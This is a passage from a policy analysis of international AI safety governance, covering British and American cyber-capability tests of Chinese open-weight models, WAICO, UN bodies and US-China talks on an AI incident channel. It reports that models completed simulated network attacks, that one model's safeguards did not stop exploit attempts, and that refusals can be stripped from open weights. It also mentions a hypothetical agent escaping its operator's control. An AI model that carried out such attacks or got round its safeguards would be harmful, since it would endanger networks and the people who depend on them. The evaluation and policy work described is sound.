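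The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from ones for people with little knowledge of cybersecurity to ones for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months before. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

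In the second kind of test, the model had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older closed model that had never been at the frontier. UK AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck just as easily from poor planning as from a lack of hacking skill.

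Together, the tests suggest a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI independently also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different tests, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible.

Cost could matter as much as ability. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude Opus, so they may not need the best model.

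The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the weights as still due by 27 July, so they evidently tested the model as a hosted service. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the hosting limited them to selected tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

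Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The newest Chinese model was therefore the best open model yet but still far behind, which fits UK AISI's warning that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap might not hold. That estimate compares GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the large jump in cyber abilities that UK AISI saw in April 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

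### Objections to the tests

The Chinese government does not appear to have responded publicly to CAISI's reports. Chinese developers have been more willing to dispute them, mainly by publishing their own test scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 at software engineering. CAISI used a test it had never published, so that no model could have learned the answers during training. That is a good reason to keep the test secret, but it also means Z.ai can't check the result.

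A more serious objection is that CAISI compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including filters that run outside the model and block dangerous requests. It tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service, and acknowledges that tests through that service could have given different results. The comparison is a fair guide to what a criminal can download, but it is less fair as a judgment of how carefully Z.ai runs its own product.

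CAISI's figures can also make Chinese models look safer than they are. CAISI left in place the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model, although people with the weights can remove them, so the results show only the minimum that a determined user could get out of the model. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

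Some of the tests are small or simplified. CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests has only 30 items. Its biological test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, and a wrong answer is of little use to a terrorist. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

The DeepSeek report is the easiest to criticise because it mixed security with politics and trade. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". Customers may reasonably ask whether a model repeats party narratives, but that has nothing to do with whether it can help with a cyberattack, and a finding on market share belongs in a different kind of report. A Chinese reader could easily dismiss the whole document as an argument for buying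 American. The GLM-5.2 report is harder to dismiss because it keeps to capabilities, security and safeguards, apart from a short passage on the company's finances.

### Joint work

Testing with Chinese participation has been rare. Singer and colleagues mention that Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, but there is little public detail about the work. Singapore's best-known project of this kind was its AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which examined how language models behave in Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. IMDA, the regulator that organised the challenge, names the American non-profit Humane Intelligence as its partner (IMDA, 2025). The Beijing academy may have contributed to the challenge or to a separate project.

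Singapore is a natural host for such work. It led much of the Network's joint testing, and MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, a government press release from February 2025, presents the challenge alongside the Network's language exercise. A test for bias and cultural misunderstanding is also less sensitive than one for hacking. The challenge shows that a member of the Network can work with a Chinese institution, but not that either side would share the results of a test for dangerous capabilities.

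Private organisations have gone further than governments on the problem of open weights. In 2026 Concordia AI held workshops on it in Paris and Shanghai, the Shanghai one with FAR.AI, an American research organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) builds on those discussions. Concordia AI and Z.ai produced it jointly, and it is meant to accompany a second version of the Shanghai framework from July 2026. It cites UK AISI's research several times, including a study of the gap between open and closed models.

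### Testing before the weights are public

Foreign institutes can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, but only after its release, when it can no longer be withdrawn. CAISI took three weeks to evaluate GLM-5.2, which is quick for a detailed evaluation, and by then anyone could have copied the model. Testing before release can still affect the release, but the developer has to agree to it.

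Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning. They recommend that developers assess the most dangerous version of a model that a well-funded group could make from the weights, not just the version they plan to publish. They also recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, since developers cannot add safeguards to open models after release. In the yellow zone, a developer would release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it would suspend the release.

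The weak point is Tse and colleagues' rule for how much testing a model needs. They reserve the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier. Models level with the frontier need standardised tests, and models "well below" it, a term they do not define, need only lighter ones. On the British figures, every leading Chinese model has trailed the frontier by months, so a developer could argue that none of them has yet needed an outside audit. But a model can be dangerous without being the best. Tse and colleagues reason that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get elsewhere, but closed models with the same abilities usually come with controls that the open one lacks.

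Z.ai had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

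*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that Z.ai published the weights after only about two weeks of evaluation, and contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai defended openness by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools. It reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects with the model, which suggests the benefit is real. But Z.ai chose the partners and produced the published scores itself. It claims GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently certified the results.

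A foreign institute could test the model during those two weeks. Z.ai could give UK AISI the same controlled access as its security partners without handing over the weights, although it might still need permission under China's export controls. The company would get an independent result to show customers who do not rely on its own figures, and the institute would have time to warn defenders before the model spread. Singapore or Britain would be an easier first partner than CAISI, which has called its subjects adversaries. The arrangement would still depend on Z.ai's goodwill, much as UK AISI's access to American models depends on their developers' goodwill.

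The published American and British tests concentrate on Chinese models with open weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested two closed ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao, in its 2026 report. If Chinese companies began to keep their most capable models private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, foreign testers would have to ask for access to the best Chinese systems as well as the best American ones.

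## Where China and the Network's members differ on international cooperation

Foreign testers who wanted to examine a closed Chinese model would probably need consent from the Chinese government as well as the developer. Since 2023, China has set out its own approach to intergovernmental cooperation on AI in an initiative, an action plan and a treaty. This approach differs from the Network's, though on several points the United States disagrees with its own allies more than China does.

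### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is still current policy: when China (2025) contributed to a UN commission's work on AI in November 2025, it submitted the initiative's text again. The opening asks governments to give development and *anquan* equal weight. The Chinese government then calls on them to:

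- respect each other's sovereignty, and not use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's affairs;
- test and assess AI according to its level of risk, and keep it under human control;
- avoid exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back;
- give developing countries a larger voice, and discuss an international AI institution within the UN.

China repeated much of this in the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, July 2024), which calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" as AI spreads.

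The longer *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in full by Xinhua (2025), followed a year later. It calls AI a potential "international public good". Most of its 13 points deal with infrastructure, data, industry, energy, standards and training. The one on safety is fairly specific: governments should assess risks promptly, manage systems by category and level of risk, build a testing system and share information about threats. A member of the Network could support nearly all of that point, but the plan sets no thresholds and does not assign the testing to anyone.

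Chinese ministries added their own plans at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, the economic planning agency published a plan for building AI capacity around the world, and the industry ministry published one on ethics. The CAC, which foreign officials have seldom met, proposed international cooperation on trustworthy AI agents. The newsletter's author, Alex Colville, expects all three to become more active abroad.

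### WAICO's members and mandate

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day China released the action plan. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia also signed.

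Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, records their signatures in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. *Waico*, a commentary in the Singaporean newspaper The Business Times, points out that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29.

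China's National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) ratified the agreement on 6 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but this may apply only to Russia, because a Russian government decree on the agreement came into force that day.

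The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). It also covers functions, decision-making and membership. Xinhua's July 2026 report on WAICO's priorities lists three kinds of work:

- building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation;
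- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects;
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body, lists the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives. But neither the Chinese nor the Russian accounts of the agreement mention a laboratory, a testing programme or any right to examine a member's models. Xinhua stresses that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development, which suggests that the organisation is not meant to carry out safety inspections.

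WAICO could still take on testing later. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed the department at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, and that an Iranian official said some members liked the idea. If members can still propose new departments, one could propose a testing programme.

### A universal forum or a group of partners

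China's initiative calls for an AI institution within the UN, where every government has a seat. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, the Network's founders instead planned cooperation "among key partners". UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported universal participation in a speech in Shanghai the day after WAICO's signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

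A small group is practical because its members can share sensitive results and agree on methods quickly. The argument for a universal group is that it has more legitimacy and that a dangerous model can harm countries that had no part in building it. These arguments don't rule out having both kinds of forum. For example, a group of technically capable states could develop tests that a UN body later adopted.

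WAICO is far from universal, since its 38 countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership. Wu (2026) reports in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* that Foreign Minister Wang Yi described it as a project China was pursuing with "like-minded" countries (*zhitong daohe*). Western ministers use the same phrase for their own partners. But WAICO is more open than the Network in one respect, because China has publicly invited everyone to join, including the United States.

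### Development or measurement

The Network's mission statement is about research on the risks of advanced AI and ways to test for them, while WAICO's first priority is access to the technology. In a speech in Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom.

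Pakistan shows why that appeals. Its foreign ministry said Pakistan would use its membership to narrow the global AI divide (Ijaz, 2026, *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member*). Pakistan has committed $1 billion by 2030 to computing infrastructure and research. A government at that stage has more immediate use for engineers and computing power than for better ways to evaluate a model's refusals.

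Developing countries need testing too. Criminals can use a model against a Pakistani bank as easily as against a British one, and Pakistan has fewer people who could judge whether the model was safe to adopt. China recognises this need in its action plan, which includes a testing system. WAICO's three priorities do not include testing, so its scope is narrower than that of the plan it came from.

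### Sovereignty and verification

Respect for sovereignty recurs in the texts China supports. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China and Russia, proposed cooperation on AI "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. For China, the principle means that other governments should not use AI to influence Chinese society, and that they should not tell China how to regulate its own companies.

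The second is harder to combine with serious safety cooperation. If two countries agreed not to train a certain kind of model, each would want to check that the other was complying, which would probably involve access to data centres or developers' records. A government that treats such access as interference could not easily prove that it had kept the agreement.

On the Network's side, the Seoul ministers supported outside evaluations but still left each government in charge on its own territory. The United States also appealed to sovereignty in 2026. In a speech to the UN General Assembly that September, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Beijing and Washington would both be reluctant to admit international inspectors, whatever they think of the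 UN.

### Export controls

In Shanghai, Xi opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. InfoCom interprets this in the context of American restrictions, which began with Huawei in 2019 and expanded in 2022 to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has reported that it was effectively shut out of China's data centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year.

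The United States justifies the controls on national security grounds. It also leads Pax Silica, which was launched in late 2025 to secure AI supply chains and which the EU has joined. Washington sees limiting China's access to chips as part of making AI safe, because it slows a rival that might use the technology for military purposes, while Beijing sees it as an example of the exclusive grouping that the 2023 initiative opposes.

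Export controls are the most substantial disagreement between China and the United States, because money and military power depend on them. The dispute is also partly about who controls which technology, since China has its own export controls and expects its AI companies to obey them. Other WAICO members have taken up China's complaint for their own reasons. Iran, which is under heavy American sanctions, warned at the Beijing meeting that "unilateral coercive measures" widen the technological gap between countries.

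The dispute need not prevent all technical cooperation, since two governments can compare methods for testing models without trading chips. But a Chinese official who sees the export controls as an attempt to hold the country back has reason to suspect any American safety proposal that would slow Chinese developers.

### Open release

China's action plan calls for cross-border open-source communities and wider sharing of the basic resources for developing AI. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" in his Shanghai speech, and two days later Alibaba announced that it would release Qwen 3.8 openly, after keeping the previous version closed.

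Colville warns against reading the speech as a promise about frontier models. The slogan dates from China's 2017 AI policy and covers shared research and technology in general, so Beijing could keep its most powerful models private without contradicting it. He also cites a Reuters report that Chinese leaders had discussed restricting foreign access to some AI products.

UK AISI focuses instead on the risks of open models, measuring how soon they acquire the hacking abilities of closed ones. But the Network's members have no common policy against open release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before China's in July 2025, encourages American companies to release open-weight models, partly so that other countries will not depend on Chinese ones. The American and Chinese governments thus both promote open models and compete to supply them to other countries.

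### Human rights

Under the Chinese text of the 2023 initiative, developers should respect *renlei quanyi*, the "rights and interests of humanity". Unlike *renquan*, the usual term for human rights, this phrase refers to people collectively, so an individual could hardly use it to object to government surveillance.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ties cooperation to shared values. Its full title names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its preamble supports cooperation with other states "that share the same values". Britain, the EU and the United States signed it in September 2024, but China has not signed.

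The difference in wording reflects a difference in how the governments use AI, especially for censorship. It has not always prevented joint statements. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, for example, which also refers to protecting human rights. Beijing seems able to accept the phrase in a general text, but an organisation built around it would be harder to accept. The issue rarely comes up in the Network's work on test methods, except when a test checks whether a model will discuss a politically sensitive subject.

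### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research once a year and may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, scheduled first for Geneva in July 2026 and then for New York in 2027.

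Governments gave the Dialogue a broad agenda that includes safe AI, help for developing countries, human rights, human oversight and open models. This made it easier to agree on the resolution, but it also makes it easy for delegates to avoid discussing dangerous capabilities.

In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China and many of America's allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States objected to a UN role in governing AI, although the panel has no power over any government or company.

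China could easily support the panel for the same reason. The panel cannot recommend policy, so it will not tell Beijing to stop a model's release, and approving it was a much smaller commitment than opening a laboratory. The vote is still significant because China accepted an outside group of scientists who may publish uncomfortable findings about Chinese models, while the United States objected to such a group.

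In its preliminary report (2026), published in July, the panel covered opportunities as well as risks and promised to avoid undue optimism or pessimism. It turned to extreme risks in September with its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres invited AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. UK AISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could both send it their test results without joining each other's organisations.

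### The September 2026 call for control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It goes further than anything China or the Network had proposed. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

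They also want UN members to explore a new international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The passages appear in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), which lists these endorsers besides the two founders:

- in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen;
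- in Asia and the Middle East: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story, described the leaders as urging binding safety measures, though their call is not itself binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call neither sets the thresholds nor creates the institution, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the time. The call remained open to more signatories.

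The absence of the two leading AI powers is the call's main weakness. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised the same doubt. Countries without frontier developers can ask for mandatory tests but cannot impose them on a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. They could make testing a condition for selling a model in their own markets, which might persuade some companies to comply.

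The list of signatories also doesn't fit a simple division between China and the West. Four of the Network's members, Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, endorsed a UN institution, which China has sought since 2023, and so did the head of the European Commission. Kazakhstan signed both the call and the WAICO agreement. China has given no public reason for not signing the call. The most likely obstacle is mandatory testing with independent access, since Chinese companies currently assess themselves.

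### Beijing and the calls for a slowdown

A July 2026 letter asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. Its signatories wanted international coordination in building tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also described the usual objection, that a pause would give China an advantage, and a proposed remedy modelled on nuclear arms control.

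Beijing does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Its closest response came in mid-September, amid further warnings from technology leaders, when Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should take the main role. His support for more governance did not amount to support for slowing AI development.

Chinese state media have made a similar argument. In November the state-run Economic Daily (2026) complained that technology was accelerating while governance was fragmented and developing countries had too little say in it. It concluded that cooperation on governance "cannot wait", but did not suggest that developers should wait for it.

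China has reason to be cautious about a simultaneous pause in AI development, because its best open models trail the American frontier by months and the pause would preserve America's lead. A pause by American companies alone would help China catch up, but Beijing can hardly campaign for that. Chinese leaders might reconsider if they came to see loss of control over AI as an immediate threat to themselves, or if an agreement to slow down also relaxed the chip controls.

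### American, British and European positions

"The West" is a misleading label in these arguments. The table compares positions in autumn 2026, with China's for reference.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern in official policy | National security and technological leadership | Security risks of frontier AI | Safety and fundamental rights | Development together with *anquan* |
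| Power over developers | Mostly voluntary access before release | Voluntary access | Legal duties under the AI Act | Filing before a public launch |
| International bodies | Rejects global control of AI; takes part in the Network | Coordinates the Network; signs agreements with allies | Member of the Network; Commission president backs exploring a UN institution | Prefers the UN; founded WAICO |
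| September 2026 call | Not listed | Not listed | Commission president endorsed it | Not listed |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |

Europe and China both regulate AI companies by law, although they want to prevent different things. Britain and the United States both rely on developers' cooperation, but Britain needs foreign partners more because the companies it most wants to test are American. Both countries refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, though Britain wanted more on global governance while the United States warned against excessive regulation.

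European governments also disagree among themselves. Germany was among the call's first signatories, but France was not. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also said France would take part in the race to build frontier models.

These differences give China an opening. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026), which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, China invited the European Commission to join WAICO in the autumn of 2026. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, so it would belong to rival Chinese and American projects if it accepted. The two memberships would be compatible in principle, because Pax Silica is about supply chains and WAICO is about access and governance, but the US government would be unlikely to agree.

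### How much they agree on

Chinese and Western governments agree most closely that people should stay in charge of AI. China's 2023 initiative asks for AI to remain under human control, and Xi repeated this in July 2026. Two months later, the leaders behind the September call used very similar wording, writing that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

China and the Network's members also agree on catastrophic misuse. China endorsed Bletchley's warning about biotechnology and cybersecurity, and the Framework lists biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. At the UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a shared definition of AI incidents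 and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). China's action plan already calls for sharing information on AI threats.

Scientists and company founders have gone further than their governments. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did the heads of Western safety organisations. Tang and Tse signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit Z.ai or the Chinese government to any limit.

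This agreement is real but untested, because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. "Human control" could mean that an operator approves an agent's riskiest actions, that a government can shut down a model, or that a developer must not build a system it cannot reliably stop. Only the last would clearly block a release. China's texts don't specify which meaning they intend, and the September call leaves its thresholds to later negotiations.

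China and the Network's members differ less than their official rhetoric suggests. Both sides identify the same catastrophic risks and would probably accept similar wording on biological weapons. They disagree about who should set the tests, who may see the results and whether chip controls belong in the same discussion. Their agreement on risks makes a limited exchange possible, but these disagreements have kept it from becoming joint testing.

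### Whose influence the forums serve

Each side suspects that the other's forum exists mainly to extend the other's power, and both have evidence. China hosts WAICO, keeps the official copy of its agreement and will probably supply much of the training. China and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN also set up an AI cooperation centre in Malaysia, which ASPI's newsletter describes as a showcase for Chinese products and standards and a base for lobbying. Xi promised similar centres with the African Union, the Arab League and a group of Latin American and Caribbean states. The Business Times argues in a commentary that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without having any formal authority.

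The Network's American member is just as open about its motives, saying it takes part to "counter authoritarian influence". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also has a section on resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. UA.News's *China calls on US to join Waico organization* presents Pax Silica as WAICO's rival, and Pax Silica is more openly strategic than either WAICO or the Network.

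Cooperation can help other countries even when it gives its sponsor influence. A Tanzanian engineer who learns from a Chinese company gains a skill, even if the company gains a customer. Kenya helped design tests for AI agents through the Network, although richer members led the work. A forum is better judged by whether its sponsor accepts any limit it would prefer to avoid. By that measure, neither the Network nor WAICO has done much. The Network cannot require the United States to show it a model, and nothing known about WAICO would require China to test one.

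China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American government was unlikely to accept, because it rejects "globalist" schemes. The choice is easier for most other countries, because Chinese officials say that WAICO's members remain free to cooperate with anyone, including the Network.

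## Official talks between China and the United States

China and the United States have discussed AI directly, outside WAICO, the Network and the UN, since May 2024, with a long gap after the change of US president. By late 2026 their leaders had agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

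The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China sent officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The meeting led to no concrete agreement.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, and neither government had shown any wish to give it to a machine, which probably made agreement easier. In July 2026, Asia Society still counted the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel had ended with the Biden administration.

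Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of the result differ. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says the leaders agreed to launch the talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it.

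### New York and Washington, September 2026

Both governments spent the summer preparing. Chinese officials repeatedly stressed how much the talks mattered to them, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report based on people briefed on the plans. The Americans wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks, and had floated the idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent them. They also planned to complain about distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's output.

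Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but it is the first only of Trump's second term.

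Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The table compares the two versions and includes one later American statement.

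| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
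| Testing models before release | Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of practices | Not among the eight points |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI". Taken literally, "SI incident" would cover only systems far beyond human ability and exclude most of the accidents the channel is meant for. But Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the difference should do little harm if the negotiators define it properly.

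Outside the agreed text, the two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders would use the dialogue to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

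### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing had objected.

China released its account of the meeting through Xinhua. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The White House had not released its own readout when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* summarised the meeting shortly afterwards.

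The American account came from officials' statements to journalists. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But it is compatible with his opposition to "globalist" control, since a deal between two governments need not involve any international body.

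Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no *major* military operation should start without human involvement. This narrower version would perhaps allow a drone to pick its own target, which the first version would prohibit.

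Neither version appears in a written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Lima statement covered much less, but both governments had put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rule that only requires a human to be "involved" would let an officer approve every recommendation without reading it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted at the end of November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

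In the Washington agreement, the two governments had also promised another exchange under the AI Dialogue in November. By early December neither appeared to have published a result, and it was unclear whether officials had held a separate session or were counting the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel still needs

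The negotiators first have to decide what counts as an incident. Bessent's proposal in New York covered only threats to national security, while the text from Washington has no such limit. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview of Shenzhen, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

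Model theft would be a poor choice for the first list of incidents to report through the channel. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. China called the accusation groundless. If Washington used the channel for such complaints, China would soon have a reason to stop answering. The list would work better if it contained only events that each government would want to hear about from the other, such as an agent that has escaped its operator's control and is attacking computers abroad.

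A telephone line between the two governments is of little use if nobody with authority answers. American officials found this in 1999, when they could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests that the two sides name the responsible departments and have officials meet technical experts regularly. He expects several departments would have to coordinate. Neither government has said which departments it would choose.

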